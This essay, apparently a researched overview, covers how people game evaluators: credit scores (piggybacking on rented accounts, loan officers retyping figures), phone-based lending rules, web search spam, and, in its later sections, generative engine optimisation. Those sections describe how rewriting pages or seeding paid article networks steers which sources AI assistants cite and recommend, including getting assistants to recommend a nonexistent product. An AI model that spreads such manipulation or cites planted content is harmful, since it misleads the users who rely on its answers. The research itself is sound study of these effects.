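The measured rate of gaming depends more on the choice of attack than on the choice of model. Against the networks in the table, the weaker attack succeeded on 3.6% of points on average, less than a quarter of the stronger attack's rate. On Mobile c36, the weaker attack succeeded on no points and the stronger one on 29%. A weak attack can also reverse a ranking. In the 2025 experiment, a third model, a specially constrained network, appeared the hardest of the three to game under the weaker attack, at 27%, but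 was the easiest under the stronger one, at 80%. A company that tests its complicated model with a crude attack may therefore conclude that the model is robust when the attack was too weak to game it. Real applicants may be no better at searching than the crude attack, but the company would lose that protection if someone sold them a better one.

Developers can account for gaming when they train a model. Geary and colleagues trained networks while calculating how each change to the model would alter people's responses. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy after gaming by 1 to 5 percentage points on seven of the nine datasets, made no difference on one and slightly reduced accuracy on the other.

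### The price of secrecy

In all these experiments, people know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an evaluator that raises its pass mark to allow for gaming but keeps the mark secret, so people have to guess it from other people's results. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their guess minus the error rate when they respond to the true rule.

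Suppose people are qualified if their score is at least 0, and can raise it by up to 2. If they know that the pass mark is 2, everyone qualified passes and nobody else does. But if they all believe it is 1.9, every qualified person with a score below 2 fails, because those below 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9 and those between 1.9 and 2 don't raise theirs at all. Guessing too high does much less harm. If everyone believes the mark is 2.1, the only qualified people who fail are those with scores below 0.1, who give up because they can't reach 2.1.

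Ghalme and colleagues simulated this case with scores on a standard bell curve, where about 48% of people lie between 0 and 2. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few past decisions. After about 30 decisions, people's guesses were nearly right, but it levelled off at about 30 points. With real loan records from the lending site Prosper and simulated responses, the price of opacity was about 9 points at first and still about 4 after each borrower had seen 4,096 past cases.

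Secrecy can also help the evaluator, if wrong guesses hold back more unqualified people than qualified ones. It does so much harm in these simulations because the evaluator has raised its pass mark and needs qualified people to clear it. An evaluator that kept the ordinary mark would do well for as long as nobody could work out its rule. The results therefore show that secrecy also hinders qualified people when an evaluator relies on them to respond correctly, not that it fails to reduce gaming. They also rest on simulated behaviour, whereas Björkegren and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure on real people in their Kenyan field experiment.

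### Who learns a secret rule anyway

People often learn about a secret rule from friends who have already applied. They can also work together to uncover it. Ghalme and colleagues describe OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from the German public to reverse-engineer the country's secret SCHUFA credit score. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) note in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* that the law may also require an evaluator to disclose its rule.

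Applicants can learn a secret scoring rule quickly. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) simulated applicants who pooled their results to identify a hidden decision tree, a rule made up of a series of yes-or-no questions. Hiding the tree helped at first, but on credit card fraud data the benefit disappeared within 100 pooled results, even though 5% of the reports were false. An applicant who can run the employer's language model at home doesn't need other people's results.

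Secrecy is unfair because people have unequal access to information. Prosper's records include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what each borrower would learn from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan with an honest application, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with little effort, but had few contacts and thought approval was out of reach. Among qualified borrowers who had seen only a few past decisions, roughly half missed out on loans they would have got if they had known the rule. Differences in people's ability to game a score already distort it, and secrecy adds to those differences because well-connected people know which features to change.

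### Partial disclosure and random rules

An evaluator can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this sometimes gives better accuracy than full disclosure, because the evaluator can tell qualified people enough to pass without telling unqualified people enough to imitate them. In the paper's example, imitating a qualified person lowers someone's utility by 0.75 and being accepted raises it by 1. Someone who knows the rule will imitate, but someone who thinks imitation has only an even chance of working will not, because the expected gain from acceptance is only 0.5.

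Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which is easier for those who are already good at both. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that a moderate amount of ambiguity works best. For any given rule, adding more possibilities can only increase the effort qualified people need to make sure they pass.

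Both schemes still hide a fixed rule, which people can eventually discover. A random rule avoids this, because the evaluator can publish the odds and draw a new rule for each applicant. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the people have a feature value of 2 and are qualified, and the other half have a value of 1 and are not. Moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equal to half the value of being accepted. Any fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because if it accepts only the 2s, all the 1s become 2s. If the evaluator instead accepts every 2 and each 1 with probability 0.5, moving raises a person's chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That isn't enough to justify the effort, so nobody moves and 75% of decisions are right.

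Geary and Gouk tested the idea on three real datasets by choosing at random between two decision trees. Some people could change enough to satisfy either tree but not both. At the level of gaming difficulty that most favoured this mixture, it was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The mixture made no difference when gaming was very hard or so easy that everyone could do it, and using more than two trees added little. Unlike a hidden tree, the mixture kept most of its advantage after applicants had pooled their results.

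Random rules can give two identical applicants different answers, which may be illegal as well as unfair. Braverman and Garg also point out that once the lottery has stopped everyone from gaming, the evaluator can see who is qualified and has an incentive to drop the lottery. Applicants who expect this will go back to gaming, so the scheme works only if the evaluator can commit to the lottery, perhaps through an outside audit of the draws.

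Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features an evaluator sees, since it is easier to hide a detail from an evaluator than to make it ignore one it has seen. In their one-feature model, noise can make decisions more accurate, because a small manipulation no longer guarantees acceptance. It can also make decisions equally accurate for two groups when gaming is harder for one than the other. Holistic evaluation usually does the opposite, giving the evaluator more detail about each person.

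## Credit scoring with more data about each applicant

Lenders find out which borrowers repay, so credit is one of the few fields where evaluators can eventually check a score against what it was supposed to predict.

A credit score estimates the chance of repayment from the applicant's record at a credit bureau, a company that collects reports from lenders. The commercial formulas are secret, but staff of the US Federal Reserve built a similar one for a 2007 report to Congress. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how it works. The staff started with about 300,000 credit records and 312 summary measures of each, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of serious late payments.

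The model first sorts people into three groups: those with at most two accounts, those with a serious blemish such as a bankruptcy or a payment 90 days late, and everyone else. Each group has its own formula, which divides every measure into bands and gives points for each band. An algorithm adds measures one at a time until another would barely help to separate people who paid from people who fell at least 90 days behind over the next 18 months. The final score is a percentile, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

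Even this conventional score uses many signals and weights them differently for different people. Borrowers can easily change some of these signals. For example, paying off a card just before applying for a loan lowers the share of the credit limit in use. The age of an account was very hard to fake, because nobody can make their own account ten years older, until people began to rent old accounts from strangers.

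### Renting a stranger's credit history

An authorised user can use a cardholder's card but isn't liable for the debt. Since 1975, US rules have required lenders to report such accounts for spouses and to consider them when a spouse applies for credit. Women had complained that lenders refused them credit because the accounts they shared with their husbands appeared only in the husband's name. But lenders generally report all authorised users without saying which are spouses, so the companies that design scores could not distinguish spouses from other users. The FICO score traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as the person's own. A new user's record immediately shows the account's whole history, including the years before that person joined.

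Credit-repair firms turned this into a business known as piggybacking. According to American Banker's *crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*, cardholders in 2007 typically earned $100 to $200 for sharing a good record, while buyers paid as much as $5,000. Buyers received only the credit history, not a card or an account number. To manipulate a score, an applicant could in effect pay a fee instead of waiting years.

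Avery and colleagues simulated how much a credit score would rise if one excellent account were added to each person's record. The account was opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. The average score rose by 6.9 points out of 100. For people with at most two accounts of their own, the average rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of borrowers in the riskiest category, subprime, moved up to the next category, but only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments did.

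The simulated account was better than most, so these gains are close to the maximum, and they don't show how many people rented such an account. The people with the least data on file had the most to gain from piggybacking. This suggests that a fuller record offers some protection, since one rented account counts for less among fifteen real ones than among two.

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced in 2007 that the next version of the score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have stopped piggybacking but also harmed genuine users. The company estimated that the change would affect more than 40 million Americans. John Ulzheimer, a former Fair Isaac manager, told American Banker that 2 million or more might lose their scores.

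Banks then objected that they relied on the FICO score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit, as American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* explains. Fair Isaac reversed its decision in 2008 and kept the accounts. It said that new technology would reduce the effect of tampering on FICO 08 while spouses and other genuine users kept the benefit.

One plan excludes authorised-user accounts altogether, and the other judges them in context. Avery and colleagues tested the effect of exclusion by refitting the Federal Reserve model without these accounts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart a model places good and bad borrowers, fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The scores of people with such accounts fell by 0.30 points on average, but by 5.21 points for those with at most two accounts of their own. The accounts had also improved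 prediction more for people with short or thin records. Exclusion would thus have made almost no difference to lenders overall but hurt new borrowers considerably. The records date from 2003 and 2004, before the trade in these accounts drew much attention, so the results reflect a period when most of the accounts probably belonged to families.

Reading an account in context keeps that value only if the model can recognise a family. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry from an identity-checking firm, describes models that discount an authorised-user account particularly when the two people share no address or surname. If FICO's method resembles this, it makes piggybacking harder but gives sellers a new feature to manipulate, and an address is easier to change than a marriage. The trade had not disappeared by 2022, when, according to SavvyMoney's *What is Credit Piggybacking?*,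 the Federal Trade Commission accused a company of cheating customers with promises to repair their credit this way. This evidence doesn't show whether piggybacking is less common than it was in 2007.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Some newer lenders collect hundreds of signals, whereas piggybacking involves only one. CDEP's *Digital credit scoring* (2023) points out that many people without access to banks have a mobile phone but no credit history. Lenders can use records of their phone use to predict repayment. By 2018 an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a digital lender.

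Björkegren and colleagues set out to measure how hard each behaviour is to change, which their simulation of retraining had assumed the designer knows. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya, and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, apps, battery level and location. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app instead offered each participant a weekly "challenge" and paid the winnings by mobile money.

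In some weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, it depended on one randomly chosen behaviour, so a participant might earn 12 Kenyan shillings, then worth about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. The rates were also random and sometimes negative, and the size of the response showed how hard each behaviour was to change.

For each extra cent per text, participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week. For each extra cent per person called during working hours, they called only about 0.5 more people. The first response is 49 times the second, but this ratio is rough because the standard errors are 66% and 57% of their respective estimates. A joint test across behaviours gives strong evidence that participants changed the behaviours they were paid to change. Some payments also affected other behaviours. Participants paid for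 missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate a manipulation cost for each behaviour, the c in the earlier cost formula ½cd². The figures below, in US cents, come from their 2026 appendix.

| Behaviour | Estimated manipulation cost |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.03 |
| Texts received | 0.04 |
| Calls made | 0.48 |
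| Calls received | 1.11 |
| People called in working hours | 1.70 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 |
| Variation in texts sent from one weekday to another | 28.15 |

Texts, which cost little to send, were easier to change than calls. Incoming texts and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, though only slightly for texts. Complex behaviours, such as the variation in the last row, were generally harder to change than simple counts.

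That last result seems to favour holistic evaluators, which can use complicated patterns, but effort may not be what makes those patterns hard to game. If someone normally sends the same number of texts every weekday, five extra texts on one day raise the standard deviation by about 2. In the table, sending five extra texts costs less than half a cent, while raising the standard deviation by 2 costs about 56 cents. Participants probably didn't see this trick, or didn't think in those terms. The estimation method also raises the estimated cost when there is only weak evidence that participants responded. An app that scheduled the texts would make the pattern easy to game.

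People also differed in gaming ability. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found behaviours about 9% easier to change. Counting differences that the survey could not explain, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people once money was at stake. In the models of Ball and of Frankel and Kartik, this variation is what makes a score less informative.

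### Two kinds of rule, hidden and disclosed

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income or an above-median score on an intelligence test. The app judged some participants by a standard rule, fitted with LASSO to their normal phone use, and others by a rule that also accounted for the estimated manipulation costs. The two income rules gave these weights, in cents per action.

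| Behaviour | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The gaming-aware rule keeps most of the weight on calls, cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters, and replaces received texts with evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate. It still uses some behaviours that people can fake. Björkegren and colleagues compared it in simulations with a simpler policy of dropping the most manipulable features, and found that the simpler policy discarded useful information.

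Björkegren and colleagues also randomized whether participants saw the rule. Some saw only the trait and the reward, while others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) between what people were paid under the rule and what their actual traits warranted, averaged over all the traits.

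| | Standard rules | Gaming-aware rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. Moving from hidden standard rules to disclosed gaming-aware ones would raise the error by only 9.3%, or about 11% when measured against hidden gaming-aware rules. The $0.51 difference between the two kinds of disclosed rule is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021), but the difference for income alone was $0.19 and could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

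People also tried to game the hidden rules, but they often guessed wrong. Across the behaviours that the rules rewarded or penalised, the estimated response went in the profitable direction only 38.5% of the time when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Many of these estimates are too imprecise to rely on individually, but the pattern suggests that secrecy worked largely by misdirecting people. Rules were also easier to keep secret in the experiment than they would be for a lender. Participants who had seen the formula for a trait never later faced a hidden rule for the same trait, and they had only a week to work out each rule, whereas borrowers can pool their guesses for years.

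Disclosure damaged the standard rules much less than the theory predicted. Using the measured manipulation costs, Björkegren and colleagues' model forecast an error of $7.78 for these rules after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. For the gaming-aware rules, the forecast of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. Real people gamed the standard rules less effectively than the perfectly calculating people the model assumes. This is a reason to treat the enormous losses in the earlier simulation as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

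The experiment provides only limited evidence about holistic evaluation. It recorded 1,000 features, but every rule used at most three of them, partly so that participants could read the formula on a small screen. Since both kinds of rule had this limit, the comparison tests which signals to use and how much weight to give them. It doesn't test whether a rule with 300 signals attracts less gaming than a rule with three.

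The predictions were also weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation between people in income and in intelligence, which reduces the typical error by about 1.5% compared with guessing the same value for everyone. A small amount of gaming can eliminate an advantage that small. Björkegren and colleagues also chose traits partly because their standard and gaming-aware rules differed noticeably, so the average benefit of anticipating gaming may be smaller elsewhere.

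People also could not improve the chosen traits by changing the behavior being measured. Making more calls this week does not raise someone's income or test score, so every response was gaming by design. Repayment is different, because some of what borrowers do to qualify for a loan may also make them more likely to repay it.

A lender that cannot run such an experiment could ask people which behaviours are easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online survey workers. Their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. For predicting income, a rule based on the guesses still had a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no real difference. Knowing roughly which signals are easy to fake may therefore help more than adding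 signals, at least when the existing ones include something as easy to change as the number of texts sent.

### When the lender's staff supply the data

Lenders evaluated applicants holistically long before they had phone data. Loan officers met applicants and formed impressions that no database recorded, which economists call soft information. Replacing this judgement with a formula removes one opportunity for favouritism and error, but somebody still has to collect the facts and type them in.

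Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied a bank that based its lending decisions on recorded facts alone. The bank had taken away loan officers' discretion over the decision, but they still had some over the inputs, and they earned more by making more loans. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers often entered it again with different figures until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were not merely correcting mistakes.

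A score can also fail without anyone entering a false figure. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes how this happened with American subprime mortgages. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, who judged them mainly by credit scores and a few other recorded facts, the lenders had less reason to find out anything else about a borrower. A borrower approved after this change was riskier than one with the same recorded data approved before it, because the earlier borrower had also passed an unrecorded check. Models fitted to the earlier loans therefore underestimated later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unrecorded checks had mattered most.

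The lender is like the employee in Holmström and Milgrom's model who neglects a task that isn't rewarded. Investors who could have seen the soft information would have had a reason to pay for it, but a lender paid for favourable impressions would have had a strong reason to make them up. The officers who retyped their applications were working with facts that are easier to check than impressions.

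### Shopping habits and bank balances

Lenders now use much more than credit bureau data. Berg, Burg, Gombović and Puri (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, examined more than 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that sent goods before receiving payment. They predicted default from traces that every visitor leaves, such as device type, email provider, time of day and whether the customer mistyped the email address. A model based on these traces ranked a customer who paid above one who defaulted 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau score and 73.6% for the two together.

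The customers had little reason to disguise the traces, so the figures measure accuracy before gaming. If customers learned of the traces, some would remain more predictive than others. An expensive phone costs hundreds of euros, but anyone can get a new email address for free or wait until morning to place an order.

Researchers and lenders are still looking for new signals. Lee, Yang and Anderson (2025) considered supermarket purchases in *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, and lenders that practise cash-flow underwriting examine the wages, bills and balances in an applicant's bank account. Researchers have measured how well such data predict repayment much more often than how people manipulate the data. In 2025 Björkegren and colleagues knew of no study but their own that had implemented rules designed to account for gaming and tested them against real manipulation.

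Their evidence from outside the experiment is mostly anecdotal. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 from it in a day. The best clue about ordinary borrowers comes from a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, where people said hoping for a larger digital loan was among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account.

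Those savings could be gaming or improvement. An applicant who borrows from a cousin and returns the money once the loan arrives has changed only what the lender sees, while one who starts saving regularly has a cushion against a bad month and may well repay more reliably. Their balances look the same on the day they apply. The lender could begin to tell them apart by looking at the account again a month after paying out the loan, and by checking whether people who built up savings before applying repaid more often than others with the same score.

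## Web search ranking under repeated revision

Web search is probably the longest record of an evaluator becoming more holistic as people adapt to it. Site owners have studied search rankings since the 1990s, and search companies have kept adding signals in response. Site owners can check their pages' positions every day, but a search engine never learns whether it showed the best page as clearly as a lender learns whether a borrower repaid.

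Site owners call this work search engine optimisation (SEO). *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) divides it into "white hat" techniques, which search engines approve, and "black hat" techniques, which they try to detect and punish by demoting or removing the page. Approved techniques can still be gaming. For example, an owner who rewords a title to match what people type into the search box follows the rules without improving the page.

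### Words, then links

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by whether they contained the words of the search. A page scored especially well if it repeated those words and few other pages used them. Site owners responded with keyword stuffing, which took almost no effort. They repeated popular search terms, sometimes in text that visitors couldn't see.

The next step was to use a signal that the page's owner did not write. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which describes the method behind the early Google, treats a link as a recommendation that counts for more if it comes from an important page. Each page divides its own rank equally among the pages it links to, so the rank of page u is

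R(u) = sum of R(v)/N(v) over all pages v that link to u,

where N(v) is the number of links on page v. The ranks depend on one another, so the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. In the paper's example, page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The ranks settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. These are also the shares of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each page. To stop this imaginary surfer from getting trapped in a closed loop of pages, the full method makes the surfer jump to a new page now and then.

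The paper calls PageRank "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", but only in a personalised version, where the surfer's jumps always lead to a page chosen for a particular user, such as that user's home page. In most of its experiments the surfer could jump to any page on the web, which gives every page some rank even if nothing links to it. If 15% of moves are jumps, close to the paper's setting, a page with no incoming links has 0.15 of the average rank and can pass on 85% of that. A thousand such pages that all link to one target raise it to about 128 times the average. The top page in July 1996 had 11,589 times the average, but 128 is enough to outrank more than 99% of pages. In the personalised version the thousand pages would add nothing, because the surfer would never reach them.

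A link farm is a group of pages built to raise other pages' rank by linking to them. *The PageRank Citation Ranking: Bringing Order to the Web* notes that a simple program can create huge numbers of pages and that any method that counts "replicable features of web pages is prone to manipulation". It also anticipates that people will buy links on important sites, but describes this as "well under control since it costs money". People will still pay if a high rank is worth more than the links cost. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) still describes link spam as probably the most common forbidden tactic in an industry worth $80 billion.

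### Judging whole sites

Content farms exploited word and link signals by publishing huge numbers of shallow articles matched to popular searches. Google's next revisions tried to judge quality more directly. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) identifies Panda (2011) as Google's first major publicly announced update. Panda demoted sites with a lot of thin content, and Penguin (2012) demoted sites that stuffed keywords or relied on artificial links. Google later added machine learning to interpret searches, first with RankBrain in 2015 and then with BERT, a language model it released in 2018.

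A search engine that favors reputable sites gives people a reason to exploit another site's reputation. In March 2024 Google announced policies against two ways of doing this. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes "expired domain abuse", in which someone buys an abandoned web address, such as a medical site's old one, and fills it with casino pages. In "site reputation abuse", a respected site hosts someone else's pages with little oversight, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site, so that those pages rank higher. Both resemble the trade in old credit card accounts, where buyers also pay for a history they did not build.

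The third policy covers mass-produced pages. Google already banned using automation to manipulate rankings, but it could no longer always tell whether software or people had written a page. The new rule therefore bans producing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings, whoever or whatever writes them.

The rule on borrowed reputation depends heavily on context. A newspaper may host advertising meant for its regular readers, or a coupon section if it gets the coupons directly from merchants. These exceptions protect legitimate arrangements, but they also show everyone else what to imitate. Three months after the announcement, Google expanded its explanation of how closely a publisher had to be involved in its coupons. The European Commission later opened an investigation into the policy. Google calls the investigation misguided in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* and says that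 a German court had found the policy valid and consistently applied.

Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) predicted that the March ranking changes, together with work since 2022, would reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40%. When the rollout ended in April, Google reported a 45% reduction. Google measured this itself and did not publish its definition of low quality or the searches it used. The figure does not cover the ban on borrowed reputation, which began on 5 May, and it would not include whatever replaced the content that Google had just learned to detect.

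### A year of product-review searches

The most detailed independent evidence comes from the period just before these policies. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results) and saved the top 20 results. They ran the searches in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking.

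The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine, which searched a 2022 collection of 200 million popular pages and ranked them by matching words. The last column of the table covers only the sites that appeared most often, which they classified by hand.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
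|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| Whole 2022 collection | 2.35% | 7% | not classified |

ChatNoir, the simple word-matching engine, returned the least spam. One likely reason, as Bevendorff and colleagues suggest, is that site owners optimise for Google and Bing and nobody optimises for ChatNoir, so the result doesn't show that word matching resists gaming. ChatNoir also found fewer reviews, which the searches were meant to find. Google did much better than Bing, even though it is presumably the bigger target, so the quality of an engine's defences seems to matter.

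Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a Google update, and the updates of August and September 2022 removed several entirely. But pages with many affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates, a milder version of the swings in the retraining simulation. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages (the 95th percentile) fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it remained high.

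Magazines seemed to be the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggested that running a cheap review section under an established name was profitable. Some spam sites had probably taken over the addresses of older, genuine sites. Google banned abusive versions of both practices the following March. This looks like relocation, since gaming had moved from throwaway spam sites to sites that relied on established reputations before Google acted. It may also be a partial improvement, because even a magazine's hasty list of products is probably more useful than a page of scraped Amazon results.

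The study inferred quality from affiliate links and vocabulary rather than measuring it directly. Counting affiliate links shows how commercial the results are, but not how much gaming there is, because an honest, thorough review can carry them too. The vocabulary of pages became more repetitive over the year on all the search engines, which the researchers take as a sign that overall quality may not have improved even where affiliate spam fell.

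*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later study, also found constant change but little overall progress. When the same searches were repeated after five months, Google returned only 35.7% of the original pages for a typical search. Yet the three core updates and two spam updates during the study did not appear to have much effect on the average quality of the sites. The average could hide changes for particular kinds of search.

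### Optimising for AI-written answers

Google, ChatGPT and other services now answer many questions in prose, citing a few pages as sources. This adds a second evaluator, because a language model selects from the pages that a search step retrieves. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named attempts to influence these answers "generative engine optimization" (GEO).

"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" had GPT-3.5 answer each question from the top five Google results, after a language model had rewritten one of the five pages in one of nine ways. It measured that page's share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier sentences. The share was 19.3% for an unaltered page, 17.7% with added keywords, 25.2% with added statistics and 27.2% with added quotations. On the commercial service Perplexity, adding keywords also reduced the share and adding quotations increased it.

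In this experiment, keyword stuffing no longer worked, but citing sources did. In one of the paper's examples, attributing a sentence about Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey raised the page's visibility by 132%. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such changes add no substantial new information. A real reference at least lets readers check the claim, but a model that doesn't look up references couldn't distinguish it from an invented one.

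Later tests found much smaller effects. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same kinds of rewriting, and some new ones, on about 1,900 product and information searches, measuring how early the answer cited the page. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a reliable gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. For retail products, the best rewriting moved a page up by 0.36 places on average, whereas putting the page first in the list given to the model moved it up by 2.77. The gains also shrank towards zero as more competitors used the same method.

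### Which features win citations

Many GEO advisers recommend adding standard elements to a page, such as a list of frequently asked questions. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested this advice on 468,037 citations collected over 90 days from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They compared pages first across all websites and then only within the same website. The table shows how many more citations pages with each element received in their main dataset, which covers home internet services.

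| Element | Across websites | Within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. The elements seem to work in the first comparison because they are more common on websites that the AI services cite often for other reasons. Many site owners may be spending effort on changes that gain them nothing, like the people in Nairobi who guessed wrongly at a hidden rule.

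Pages were cited more when their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. Among pages on the same website, a title match one standard deviation closer was associated with 14.1% more citations. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations, also found that pages matching the question did better, while length and a list format made no clear difference. This kind of matching developed from word matching but is now based mostly on meaning. It can reward a page that answers the question, but also one written only to look like an answer.

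*What Gets Cited* (2026) tested 18 page features on six models. The models were far less likely to cite a page that was off topic, gave no price, had an old date or came lower in the list of sources. Formatting had no effect. Prices and recent dates are useful to readers, but a site owner can change a date without updating anything else.

Some of the strongest influences are much harder for a site owner to change. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. How often and how highly it retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in citations within websites, compared with 2.8% for all the page features together. A high position on Google helped little, because ChatGPT wrote new search queries for every answer and 97% of the pages it retrieved were outside Google's top 50. Brand names also affected its rankings. When the researchers assigned names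 to product descriptions at random and told the model so, the same description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A famous name is hard to fake because it takes years to build, but the names in this test gave the model no information about the products.

These studies measure what gets cited without assessing whether it deserves to be. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) come closer to assessing this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The sites cited in these summaries averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary first-page results. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page.

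This evidence favours the more holistic evaluator, but it has limits. About half the searches concerned sport, and the scale covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the ordinary results. The scale also mostly rates whole sites, so a payday loan advert on a respected newspaper's site would get the newspaper's score. Finally, 11% of the claims in the summaries lacked support in the cited pages, largely regardless of how credible the sources were.

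### A paid network that changed its headlines

The clearest evidence of relocation comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO company to promote a fictitious business, then traced a larger network from the accounts that published the resulting articles. They attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts on three platforms. The median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles were mainly meant for search engines and AI assistants.

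The researchers then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for recommendations in product categories that the network promoted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. The share rose to 7.2% when copies on other sites were included, and to 20% when every page that mentioned the client was included, though some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%.

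These figures do not show how many recommendations the articles caused. Clients that published more articles were not mentioned more often, and some were already well known. In March 2026, a Chinese television programme gave more direct evidence by showing a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a product that did not exist.

The network's output changed after the programme used ranked lists as its example. Articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% of the promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while those with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall. One bicycle brand's campaign kept to rankings until the end of August, then changed almost completely within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were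 misleading, then presented the brand's "real" position.

Tang and colleagues caution that clients may have wanted different articles. But if the network was avoiding detection, a filter for ranked lists would have seemed very successful while the same accounts kept posting. They recommend examining the behavior of accounts and platforms as well as the text, because it is harder to disguise several accounts posting about the same obscure brand on the same day than to disguise a headline. A vendor could still spread its articles over more accounts and days, but that would cost more.

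### Higher costs or a different trade

Each revision may have made gaming harder and removed its crudest forms. Keyword stuffing takes seconds, a link farm takes some work, and a page on a respected site costs money. Google's results contained less spam than Bing's, and Google's updates removed spam sites. Total gaming may therefore have fallen even though new tricks kept appearing.

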